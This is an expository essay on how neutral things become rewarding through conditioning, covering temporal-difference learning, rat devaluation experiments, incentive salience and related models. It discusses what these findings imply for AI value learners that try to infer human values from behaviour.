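# Learned proxies for reward in humans and what they imply for inferring human values

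## Reward, learned value and the problem of reading values from behaviour

A learned proxy for reward is something initially neutral that people come to value because it has regularly come before something they already found good. Money is the standard example. Babies don't care about banknotes, but adults work for them, worry about them and sometimes hoard them. Psychologists call this learning process conditioning and have studied it for over a century, mostly in animals. More recently it has become a practical problem for designers of value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people value and act on what they infer. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) criticizes proposals for such systems for lacking a satisfactory definition of human values. Values acquired through learning are a large part of the difficulty.

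A woman visiting her parents reaches for the biscuit tin on the kitchen shelf, as she has since she was five. She may want a biscuit and believe the tin holds some, in which case the tin is a means. Or she may have grown fond of the tin itself and would open it even if she knew it was empty, in which case it has become an end. Or she may reach for it only out of habit, though she isn't hungry and wouldn't miss the tin if her parents threw it out. In that case, the reach is left over from past learning, and we can infer very little from it about what she cares for now.

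A camera would record the same movement in each case, and more than one reading can be true at once. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives the example of a person who runs both for enjoyment and to stay healthy, which makes running both an end and a means.

### Reward and value

A primary reward is an outcome the brain treats as good without having to learn to, such as food when hungry. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error, keeps reward strictly apart from value. Reward is what arrives at a given moment. Value is an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, with later rewards counting for less:

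V = the expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Standing in a canteen queue brings no reward in itself, but it has a high value because it leads to lunch. The value function gives each situation its estimated value.

A learner that waited to see how everything turned out before correcting its estimates would learn very slowly. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, set out a way round this, the temporal-difference method. The learner uses its own estimate for the next situation as a stand-in for all the reward still to come. Its prediction error is then

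δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the situation the learner is leaving, s′ the one it is entering, and r the reward it collects on the way. A positive δ means that things are going better than expected. After each step the learner shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose a tone sounds and, one step later, a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice worth r = 1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and the learner corrects half of each error. Tones come rarely and without warning, so the value of waiting for one stays near zero. When the tone starts, the error is 0 + 0.9 × V(tone) − 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − V(tone), since nothing more follows.

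| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the juice arrives | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| After many | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

By the end, the tone comes as a surprise but the juice no longer does. The tone has become a cue, a stimulus that predicts a reward, and it has the full value of the juice although it provides no reward itself. Earlier signals can gain value in the same way. If a light starts to come reliably one step before the tone, its value will settle at 0.9, and the value of whatever reliably comes before the light will settle at 0.81. If the juice fails to arrive on a later trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the tone's value begins to fall. Schultz and colleagues matched this pattern to recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells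 fired at the juice before training and at the signal for it afterwards.

In this calculation, the tone's value is a forecast of juice, and the tone itself never becomes a reward. If the juice stops for good, the forecast falls trial by trial to zero.

### Cached values and plans

V(tone) is also a single number, so it doesn't record whether the reward was juice or a piece of apple. If the monkey drinks its fill before the session, V(tone) doesn't change until the monkey hears the tone and gets juice it doesn't want. This kind of learning is called model-free, and its stored estimates are called cached values. A model-based planner instead keeps a map of what leads to what and a reward function that assigns each outcome its worth. It looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and adds up what their outcomes would be worth now, so it can change course as soon as it knows that the juice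 has lost its appeal.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the trade-off between planning and caching. Planning adapts immediately to change, but the tree of possible futures soon becomes too large for anyone's working memory. Caching replaces this computation with a lookup, but it needs a lot of experience, and the stored values are out of date whenever the world or the person's appetite has changed.

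People use both model-free learning and planning, as shown by a task that Daw and colleagues devised and Dolan and Dayan review. Each of two opening choices usually leads to its own second stage and occasionally to the other one. Suppose a player picks the left option, lands in the stage that usually follows the right option, and wins there. A model-free learner will pick left again because left was followed by a win, while a planner will switch to right because it is more likely to lead back to the stage where the win occurred. A mixture of the two strategies fitted players' choices best, with wide differences from person to person, and a demanding second task shifted people strongly towards the model-free pattern. The division between the two strategies is probably too neat, however. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports evidence that people do learn in the model-free way,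 but also that they plan using sequences of actions that they carry out as a single unit, so what people ordinarily call a habit is likely to be several things.

These concepts make it easier to distinguish between explanations of why the woman reaches for the biscuit tin. If the tin is a means to a biscuit, she is planning, and she values the biscuit. If the reach is a leftover habit, a cached value triggers the movement without a plan.

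The tin as an end is harder to fit into the standard theory, where a value only forecasts reward and can't be the goal of planning. Rigoli proposes that the cached value the tin gained from years of biscuits enters the reward function, and from then on she plans how to reach the tin itself. One objection is that a reward function, by definition, contains no cached values. Rigoli considers this too strict, because anyone who accepts that learning can change a reward function must let learned value into it somehow. He also cites rats that kept working for a cue after experimenters had spoiled the food it signalled.

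### Working back from behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. This takes an assumption about how people choose, because the choices of someone who acted at random would reveal nothing. The usual assumption is that better actions are more likely without being certain:

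P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a and choosing well afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the person nearly always picks the best one. Suppose that for some person tea has a Q of 1 and coffee a Q of 0, and that β is 2. The chance of choosing tea is then e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. An observer who sees this person choose tea 88 times in 100 can infer that β times the difference in Q is about 2, but can't tell from the choices alone whether the person has a mild preference and chooses reliably or has a strong preference and chooses less reliably. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore follows the common practice of fixing the randomness at a standard level and measuring reward in the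 resulting units.

The formula is awkward for acquired values because it has a single term, Q, for everything that systematically moves a choice. Appetite for biscuits, love of the tin and a habit of reaching for it would all go into Q. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object to the related assumption that the person already acts near-optimally, because some people are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying one film genre after another. The woman at the tin may have the opposite problem of having thoroughly learned something that is no longer true.

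### What to count

A strict definition that counts only primary rewards as a person's values is tidy, but it excludes most of what people would say they live for, including books, money and attachment to a particular friend, as distinct from company in general. A machine using this definition would register no loss if a reader's library were traded for a well-stocked fridge. The definition would not exclude addiction either, since Rigoli allows that addictive drugs count as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in practically everyone.

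A broader answer counts whatever people pursue as a value. This includes the library again, but it also includes every craving, even those the person wants to be rid of. Sotala takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. A record of the addict's purchases would show only the desire for the drug.

People who write about reward do draw lines somewhere in between, but they rely on more than the learning process to do so. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) counts money among the rewards that people maximise but leaves out drugs of abuse, on the ground that they exploit the brain's reward mechanisms without reliably serving welfare or evolutionary fitness. Most readers will agree with this division, but it depends on a prior view of what is good for people, which is what a value learner has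 to find out. Sotala proposes a definition closer to the learning itself, in which human values are concepts that summarise the situations where a person has previously met with reward, and that the person now values for their own sake. Such a value would survive the loss of the original reward, whereas a merely instrumental value would fade. By that test alone, a craving that outlived all the pleasure of smoking would count as a value. Sotala leans towards counting only what people also enjoy, but calls this a conjecture.

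### Five cases

Any proposal about acquired values has to cope with cases that pull in different directions.

Money is the easiest learned proxy to explain. A retired bookkeeper might have more savings than she will ever spend and still move them every spring to whichever bank pays a quarter of a per cent more. Rigoli suggests that a mind might work this way because tracing each pound to the meals and heating it could buy would be too laborious, and pursuing money directly is a shortcut that works well in most circumstances. The bookkeeper's shortcut may no longer serve its purpose, but we can't be sure that money has stopped being a means for her, because it still buys things and a large balance gives some protection against a bad year.

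Two men on the same night shift became friends because one of them had a car and could give the other a lift. The plant closed eleven years ago and both now have cars, but they still meet on Thursdays. The strict answer can partly account for this. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonding and joint activity with adults, so company itself may well be a primary reward. But neither man was born attached to the other, and neither would accept an equally pleasant stranger as a replacement. It is an open question whether the old lifts to work still influence the friendship through cached value. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition*, by Hackel and colleagues (2019), applies the distinction between cached and planned value to social attitudes and to the choice of whom to deal with.

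A smoker has decided to stop after a diagnosis of lung disease, but finds the decision hardest to keep when the packet is in view. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review by Story and colleagues (2014), models such a person's overall value for an action as a weighted average of a planned value and a cached one. As an invented example, suppose that not smoking has planned and cached values of 0, while smoking a cigarette has a planned value of −1 and a cached value of 3. With equal weights, the cigarette's overall value is +1, so the smoker will probably light up while still believing, correctly, that it is a bad idea. An observer who fitted the choice rule to this behaviour would estimate the cigarette's value at +1.

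A man with Parkinson's disease, in which the brain's dopamine cells progressively die, is prescribed a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors directly. He had never been interested in betting, but some months later he is spending his evenings and his pension on slot machines, as a minority of patients on such drugs do. He says that he wants to play, and he hides bank statements and invents errands so that he can, so his gambling doesn't look automatic. His case differs from the smoker's in that the gambling took hold while he was taking a medicine for his tremor.

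The automatic daily routine is the mildest of the five. A commuter drives home by the same road every evening and stops at the same coffee shop every morning. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022) treats the coffee stop as probably a habit, which gives way to planning when the shop is closed and the commuter has to think of making coffee at home. If a shorter road opens and he keeps taking the old one, he may like the view, but more probably he hasn't thought about switching.

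Observers are slow to think of that second explanation. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map and a figure travelling between work and home. After the figure had made two trips by its usual route, 94% predicted that it would take a newly opened shortcut. After eight trips, 86% still did. Real travellers are less alert to shortcuts. In virtual-maze studies that the paper cites, most people who had repeated a route nine times then missed half of the shortcuts that opened up.

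## How neutral things become rewarding

If the woman now wants the biscuit tin for its own sake, years of finding biscuits in it must have changed what she wants, not only what she expects. It is easy to show that expectations change, since a dog that has often heard its bowl clatter before dinner will come running at the sound. It is much harder to show that the dog has come to want the clatter for its own sake, and most experiments that try to show this kind of change use rats.

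### Working for a cue

The standard experiment has two stages. First, a light repeatedly comes on and food follows, whatever the rat does, until the rat heads for the food cup as soon as it sees the light. Then the experimenter puts two levers in the cage. One turns on the light for a second or two, the other produces a signal that never came with food, and neither brings any food. If the rat presses the first lever more, the light is a conditioned reinforcer, a cue that an animal will work to obtain even when the original reward doesn't follow.

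Neutral cues paired with reward dependably become rewarding themselves. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (King, Tripi and colleagues, 2021) describes 1,528 rats that were shown a lever for eight seconds before food arrived. The rats later learned to poke their noses into a hole when this earned them only three more seconds with the lever. Those that had approached the lever rather than the food cup in earlier sessions did this most.

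The simplest formal account of the pairing stage is the Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V is the value of the cue, R is the value of the reward that follows it on a given trial, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This is the same prediction-error learning as in the tone and juice example, but it ignores the timing of events within a trial. Suppose the light's value starts at 0, the food is worth 10, and α is 0.2. On the first pairing, the error is 10, so the light's value rises by 2. On the second, the error is 8, so it rises by another 1.6.

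Suppose the experimenter now gives the rat the same food without the light, then injects the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After two or three such meals, the rat refuses the food.

| Event | Light on? | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First pairing with food | Yes | 2 |
| Second pairing | Yes | 3.6 |
| Third pairing | Yes | 4.88 |
| Food, then sickness | No | 4.88 |
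| First lever press: light, no food | Yes | 3.90 |
| Second lever press: light, no food | Yes | 3.12 |

As with the monkey that drank its fill before the session, the cached value does not change, because the rule updates V only on trials when the light appears. A rat that wanted the light only as a way to get food would work out that the light leads to something disgusting and leave the lever alone. Spoiling the food therefore shows whether a cue is only a means to food or has become an end in itself.

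### What rats do when the food is spoiled

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. The rats later fell ill after drinking sugar water, but they still pressed a lever to get the cue. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

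In 2007 Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, obtained the same result with flavoured sucrose pellets. One group of rats ate the pellets and received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections on alternate days, so that they would not associate the food with illness. Both groups then pressed more for the pellet cue than for a control cue, with no significant difference between the groups. The paper lists only eleven rats for this experiment, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in the poisoned group. A second batch of rats also showed no effect of spoiling the food. Their preference for the cue grew over three days of testing, although the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that it should have faded. Some of that growth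 presumably came from the rats learning which lever produced which cue.

The same laboratory also produced a cue that rats wanted only as a means to an end. The method relies on the full Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which the error is the reward minus the combined value of all the cues present. Suppose a rat has learned that one light means banana pellets and another means grape pellets, and it likes the two equally. The experimenter then plays a new tone with the grape light and delivers banana. The light already predicts a reward worth 10, so the error is 10 − (10 + 0) = 0 and the tone gains no value. But the banana flavour is unexpected, and only the tone could have predicted it, so the rat learns that the tone signals banana.

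Five rats with this training pressed for the tone about as readily as for a fully trained light. Burke and colleagues describe a companion study in which rats completely stopped pressing for such a cue after the experimenters spoiled the food. So rats will work for a cue either because of the particular food it leads to or because of some value that no longer depends on the food, and the pressing looks the same in both cases until the food is spoiled.

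### Cues at one remove from food

A cue can also gain value from another cue. Rigoli describes an experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1980, in which animals first learned that a light came before food and then, in sessions without food, that a tone came before the light. Psychologists call the tone a second-order cue. When Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone.

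A likely explanation is that the tone took on the light's value while the light still had some, and the animals stored that value without linking it to food. Rigoli concludes that the further a cue is from the original reward, the less its value depends on that reward. If he is right, this matters a lot for people, because almost everything adults pursue is more than one step from food or warmth.

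The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. Rescorla measured the animals' conditioned response, their trained reaction to a cue, but not whether they would work to make the tone appear. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has spoiled the food and then tested whether animals will work for a second-order cue. The two experiments are also hard to reconcile, because a light lost its effect on Rescorla's animals in circumstances where Parkinson's rats kept working for one. Rigoli's explanation is that a first-order cue is partly a means and partly an end. That may be right, but it may also be that rats think about food when searching a food cup and not when pressing for a light.

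Half of the missing experiment has been done. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, trained 37 rats in two experiments that differed in the order of training. In one, the rats heard a first sound just before a second sound twelve times, before either had been paired with food. The second sound was then paired with sucrose pellets. The rats connected the first sound with food, since they searched the food cup when they heard it. But they didn't press a lever to hear it any more than they did for a control sound, although they did press for the second sound. In the other experiment, the second sound was paired with pellets before the two sounds were paired with each other, and the rats did press for the first sound.

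Temporal-difference learning gives the same pattern, because the first sound can gain only as much value as the second already has. Knowing that a signal leads to food and wanting the signal therefore seem to be separate, at least in rats. Burke and colleagues also found evidence for this in rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. These rats learned as well as others that a cue meant food, but they showed no preference for the lever that produced the cue.

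### Are cues only signposts?

Some psychologists doubt that cues acquire value at all. In *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (2010), Timothy Shahan explored the idea that cues act as signposts. Drivers look for the motorway sign and change lanes to follow it without valuing the sign itself. Similarly, a rat might press for a light because the light has helped it find food.

Food itself can signal where to find more food. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which food in one place meant that the next food would be somewhere else. Pigeons that had just eaten went to the other place, whereas simple strengthening should have made them repeat what they had just done. Children behaved similarly in a later study. This is good evidence that rewards carry information, but it doesn't imply that pigeons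 don't value food. Likewise, a cue that guides an animal might also be something the animal wants.

Better support for signposts comes from tasks in which animals respond just to find out whether food is coming. The information itself is probably what attracts them. Another explanation, which *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* calls the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis, is that the good-news signal has become valuable through pairing with food, but animals that respond also get a bad-news signal when no food is coming. Suppose food worth 10 arrives half the time. By the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the good-news signal settles at 10, the bad-news signal at 0, and an uninformative signal at about 5. The two informative signals also average 5, so an animal that cared only about the value of signals would have no reason to find out.

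The spoiled-food experiments are the main problem for a pure signpost view, because a sign that leads to food the rat refuses to eat should be useless to it. A defender could reply that the rats fell ill in their home cages and didn't connect the illness with food in the training chamber. But the rats that stopped pressing for the banana tone must have made that connection, if they fell ill in similar circumstances. The order-of-learning experiment is also a problem, because the first sound signaled food in both versions but the rats worked for it in only one.

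A reviewer whose comments appear with *Preconditioned cues have no value* objected that that experiment's main analysis pooled the first sound with the second, so strong pressing for the second could make the first look effective too. The reviews also include doubts about whether working for a cue is a good measure of cached value. Those doubts are fair, given that rats worked for the banana tone even though it had no cached value.

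Another kind of test changes the cue rather than the food. *Reexposure to a Conditioned Reinforcer Following Outcome Elevation and Devaluation* (Nerz, Bond and colleagues) summarises an experiment by Stahlman, Elliott and Leising (2021) that paired a cue rats worked for with a mild foot shock. Rats that had not met the cue again after the pairing pressed for it about as much as rats that had received the cue and the shock at separate times. Pressing dropped only in rats that had met the cue once more, with or without a second shock. If the cue were only a signal, a single pairing should have been enough to reduce pressing, because the cue now signalled pain.

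Rats treat food in much the same way. In a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine that Rigoli reviews, rats that had learned to press for food when hungry pressed just as much after a full meal, as long as no food came. Once they had eaten the food while full, they soon stopped pressing. Like the food, the cue in the shock experiment seems to have been an outcome whose value the animal has to learn by experiencing it. This counts against the signpost view, but it doesn't fit the simplest cached-value account either, because under the Rescorla–Wagner rule the cue should have lost value at the moment of the shock. A follow-up by Nerz and colleagues with 24 rats paired the cue once with a better or worse food and found no differences between the groups. One pairing may have been too few, because at a learning rate of 0.2 it closes only a fifth of the gap between the old and new values.

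Rigoli's review lacks the experiment that would best test whether animals value a cue itself. Researchers would train animals on a second-order cue, which predicts another cue that predicts food, then make the food aversive and see whether the animals will work for the second-order cue. If they kept working for it, their effort would be hard to explain unless they wanted the cue itself, because the cue would now predict only food they no longer want. For now, the evidence favours the view that rats come to value some cues and also use cues, often the same ones, as signals for food.

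### How long the value lasts

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an acquired value should disappear quickly if nothing renews it. For the two men from the night shift, suppose each meeting without a lift counts as one trial with no reward, and α is again 0.2. Then 80% of the value that came from the lifts would remain after the first such meeting and about 1% after the twentieth. The men have been meeting on Thursdays for eleven years. If the rule is even roughly right, value left over from the lifts can't be why they still meet, and the evenings must provide rewards of their own.

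The rule may be wrong about this. Animals do eventually stop working for a cue that never brings food, but Rigoli points out that the cue may not have lost its value. In ordinary conditioning, a response that has died out in one chamber can return when the animal meets the cue in another chamber, or after a rest. Researchers don't yet know whether an acquired value can return in the same way, or whether a cue needs long training to keep its value after its food is spoiled. Actions do seem to need long training to persist after the food is spoiled, so the same is plausible for cues, but this hasn't been tested.

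Pairing can also make a neutral thing unpleasant, or make it attractive by linking it with relief. Rats avoid a lever that turns on a signal for shock, and they prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. Rigoli cites both findings but adds that no one has established whether animals want the safety signal for itself or only because it means safety.

### Money, tokens and liking

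Very little of this has been shown in humans. In a gambling task that Rigoli cites, people avoided options whose payout appeared with a cue for punishment, and in a 1976 study children worked for a visual cue that had come before a reward. Neither result shows that people wanted or avoided the cue for its own sake. The most important step here, in which a cue keeps attracting effort after its reward has turned bad, has been shown only in rats.

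Money seems the obvious human example, but it is a bad subject for a test because people have good reason to want it as a means. John Stuart Mill used the example long before there were any experiments, and Burke and colleagues list money among the cues that "seem to have a value of their own". The same problem applies to the poker chips that John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to work for in the 1930s, because the chimpanzees could put them into a machine for grapes. To run the spoiled-food test on money, an experimenter would have to spoil everything money can buy. The nearest natural event is the withdrawal of a currency, after which most people lose interest in the old notes, which suggests that much of their value was as a means.

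The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought money was special because it comes before so many different primary rewards. He called such things generalized reinforcers and gave praise and good school grades as other examples. A person who has just had lunch has little use for a meal voucher but can always find a use for cash. This explains why money is useful more often, but not why people would value it as an end. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also gives a cue no extra value for predicting several kinds of reward. A cue that comes before food worth 10 on some days and water worth 10 on others still settles at 10.

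Rigoli judges that experiments offer modest support at best, and no definitive proof, for Skinner's view that generalized reinforcers have special properties. He suggests instead that a cue's value depends on the number of settings in which it has led to reward. Someone who has spent money in the markets of several towns should then value money more than someone who has used only one market. Some circumstantial evidence fits this idea, but it still needs a systematic test.

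Working for something is different from liking it, and researchers can measure liking in people by asking them. Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing after it has appeared alongside something pleasant or unpleasant. In a typical experiment, people see unfamiliar faces or invented brand names next to attractive or disgusting pictures, then rate how much they like the faces or names. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* and found a moderate average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. The effect was stronger in people who were aware of which things had been paired, and weaker after the faces or names had appeared several times on their own.

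So people can learn to like things as well as want them, which makes it more believable that the woman is truly fond of the tin. Still, rating a stranger's face a little higher is very different from missing a particular friend, and people give up nothing to make a rating. Since awareness plays a role, people may also be deliberately revising their opinion of a face after noticing that it appears with pleasant things. That would be closer to forming a judgement than to how a rat learns to value a light.

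### Ends taken over from other people

People may also acquire ends by imitation, not only through pairing with reward. Rigoli argues for a process he calls imitative incentive learning, in which someone infers what another person wants and starts to want it too.

Most of the studies that look relevant can be explained another way. In one, people who made choices about money on a partner's behalf shifted towards the partner's degree of patience. But they got feedback on every choice, and the partner's approval may have acted as an ordinary reward. In another, people came to prefer a symbol after seeing someone else choose it, but the symbols led to money, so they may just have taken the choice as a hint about which symbol to pick. In a third, reading about someone who wanted money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. The story may have reminded them of a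 goal they already had rather than given them a new one.

The best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task made no difference to how well they did. They then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to earn them. Afterwards, discs improved their performance on another task, although they had never exchanged a disc for anything or seen one come before a treat. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself. A sceptic could say that small children want whatever other children are getting, and that the disc was a means to being treated the same. It would help to know whether they would still work for discs when alone, with nobody to see how many they had.

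Something neutral can also become rewarding when a person adopts it as a goal. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) starts with a problem it calls the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does, so an animal has to work out for itself how good an outcome is. The paper's answer builds on theories of bodily needs. The brain stores a desired level, or setpoint, for each need, and the reward from an action is the amount by which it brings the animal closer to its setpoints.

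Suppose someone is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. The straight-line distance to the setpoints is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²), about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²), about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. A unit that meets the larger need is therefore more rewarding, and anything beyond the setpoint has zero or negative reward.

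Juechems and Summerfield suggest that as people learn, they add setpoints of their own for things like financial stability, moral worth or professional status. Someone who resolves to save £10,000 would then find each deposit rewarding, even if deposits had never been paired with another reward. They offer this as an explanation for why people work so hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing is the only apparent reward.

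The setpoint account describes the retired bookkeeper differently from conditioning. If she has a setpoint for savings and passed it long ago, another quarter of a per cent in interest should not matter to her. Since she still moves her money every spring, either the setpoint has risen with the balance or she values money in some other way. An observer may also mistake a goal someone has been told to pursue for something they value in itself. Rigoli gives the example of a laboratory volunteer told to read words and ignore their colours. The volunteer has a goal, but may only want to look competent or avoid being bored.

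None of these processes explains very well how people come to care about something abstract, such as respecting tradition, since conditioning experiments use simple stimuli like lights and tones. Rigoli conjectures that people abstract such values from concrete things they already value. For example, a child wins approval for going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents, and comes to value each of these separately through pairing. On this account, her brain later identifies respect for tradition as what they have in common, and she then pursues that even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her for it.

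Rigoli says that this conjecture is speculative and untested. If correct, it would help explain why people can hold a value consistently across new situations. But it doesn't specify which abstraction the child will form. Services, clothes and deference are all traditional, and they may also all please her parents, so she could come to value either tradition or her parents' approval. The two would lead to different behavior once she left home or her parents stopped going to services.

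## Wanting that comes apart from liking

If a rat presses a lever to see a light, we can infer that it wants to see the light, but not that it enjoys seeing it. People can also want something without enjoying it much. A smoker who has decided to stop may feel a strong urge to smoke on seeing a packet on the table, even if the last few cigarettes gave little pleasure.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call this pull incentive salience. They also call it "wanting", using quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which involves having a goal and expecting something from it. The pull can occur without either. Liking is the pleasure of receiving a reward. People mostly like what they want, so we can tell the two apart only in unusual circumstances.

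Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, give three signs that a cue has incentive salience. An animal approaches the cue and may even try to eat it. It works harder for the absent reward after encountering the cue. It also works to get the cue itself (conditioned reinforcement), but they trust this sign less than the others because an animal might press a lever out of habit. The attraction can be irrational, as when some crack users scrabble after white granules that they know aren't cocaine.

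### The salt experiment

Berridge and his colleagues argue that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends partly on its past pairing with a reward and partly on the state of the animal's body, which the brain takes into account each time the animal meets the cue.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which rats came to pursue a cue for something they had only ever found disgusting. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with two levers. A tube squirted sugar water into the rat's mouth when one lever slid out of the wall, and water about three times as salty as the sea when the other did. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

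After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, which these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it, gnawed it and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored a third lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever no longer attracted them.

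A cached value can't explain this. The salt lever had always come before a nasty taste, so its cached value should have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt again and liked it. But the experiment doesn't separate wanting from liking. When the rats tasted the salt later that day, they mostly licked their lips instead of gaping in disgust, so their liking had changed along with their wanting.

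*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares this result with experiments that seem to show the opposite, in which animals have to experience an outcome in a new state before they act on its new value. Balleine's rats fit that description, since they kept pressing for food after a full meal until they had eaten some while full. A likely explanation is that his rats were performing a learned action, while the salt-starved rats were reacting to a cue. A change in appetite may affect responses to cues immediately but affect learned actions only through experience.

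### A formula for need

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this idea into a formula. They start from the standard value of a situation and scale the next reward, r, by a new factor:

incentive value = κr + γV(s′)

The factor κ (kappa) is a positive number that reflects how the body's present state compares with its state during learning. If nothing has changed, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Hunger raises κ for food cues above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. These shifts change how strongly the cue attracts without changing its stored value.

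In the earlier example, a tone comes just before juice worth 1, and a light comes one step before the tone. Suppose the monkey is now much thirstier than it was in training, so that κ is 3. The tone's pull triples to 3. The light has no juice directly after it, so its pull stays at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Need therefore increases the pull of the cues closest to the reward. If the model holds for nicotine, a bad day will increase the pull of an open packet of cigarettes far more than that of a tobacconist's sign two streets away.

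Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction in rats trained to expect one signal, then a second, then sugar. Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which raises dopamine, followed by a month without the drug. Afterwards, cells in these rats' ventral pallidum, a brain region that relays information about rewards, responded more strongly to the second signal. Their responses to the first signal and to the sugar did not increase in the same way.

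Multiplication fails for the salt lever, though, because multiplying a negative value by a positive number only makes it more negative. For such cases Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ to the reward instead. Suppose the salt cue has a learned value of −1.3, the figure they use in their simulations:

| κ | Multiplying: −1.3 × κ | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
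| 5 | −6.5 | +0.31 |

A negative κ would reverse every ranking. If weak, medium and strong salt water were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the strongest the best. Adding a constant instead keeps them in order, so the least bad option becomes the most attractive.

Having two formulas is a weakness because someone has to decide which one applies, and the obvious way is to look at what the animal did. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also found that the additive formula doesn't match dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. In animals that had learned about the salt cue while their sodium was normal, dopamine barely responded to the cue, whether or not they were short of sodium at the test. By contrast, with a salt value of −1 and κ at 3, the additive formula predicts a change from −1 to about +0.1.

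Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a neater explanation of the salt result. In their model the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by current need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the lever has a salt value of 1. A rat might give salt a weight of −1 when it has plenty of sodium and a weight of 2 when it is starved of sodium. The lever's value then changes from −1 to 2 without any new learning. The same formula covers hunger and thirst.

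Both models imply that a cue should also lose its pull as soon as its reward loses its appeal, but this happens only sometimes. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats eat their fill and found that the dopamine response to a food cue dropped rapidly, before the rats had encountered the cue and the food together again. But the rats in the spoiled-food experiments kept pressing for a cue after the food had made them ill. Learned disgust may work differently from fullness, or the pressing may have been partly habit.

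### Sweetness without dopamine

To separate liking from wanting, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works for a reward. Berridge watched the animal's face. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. An experimenter can put a drop of liquid into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, even if the rat would never have gone to get the liquid itself.

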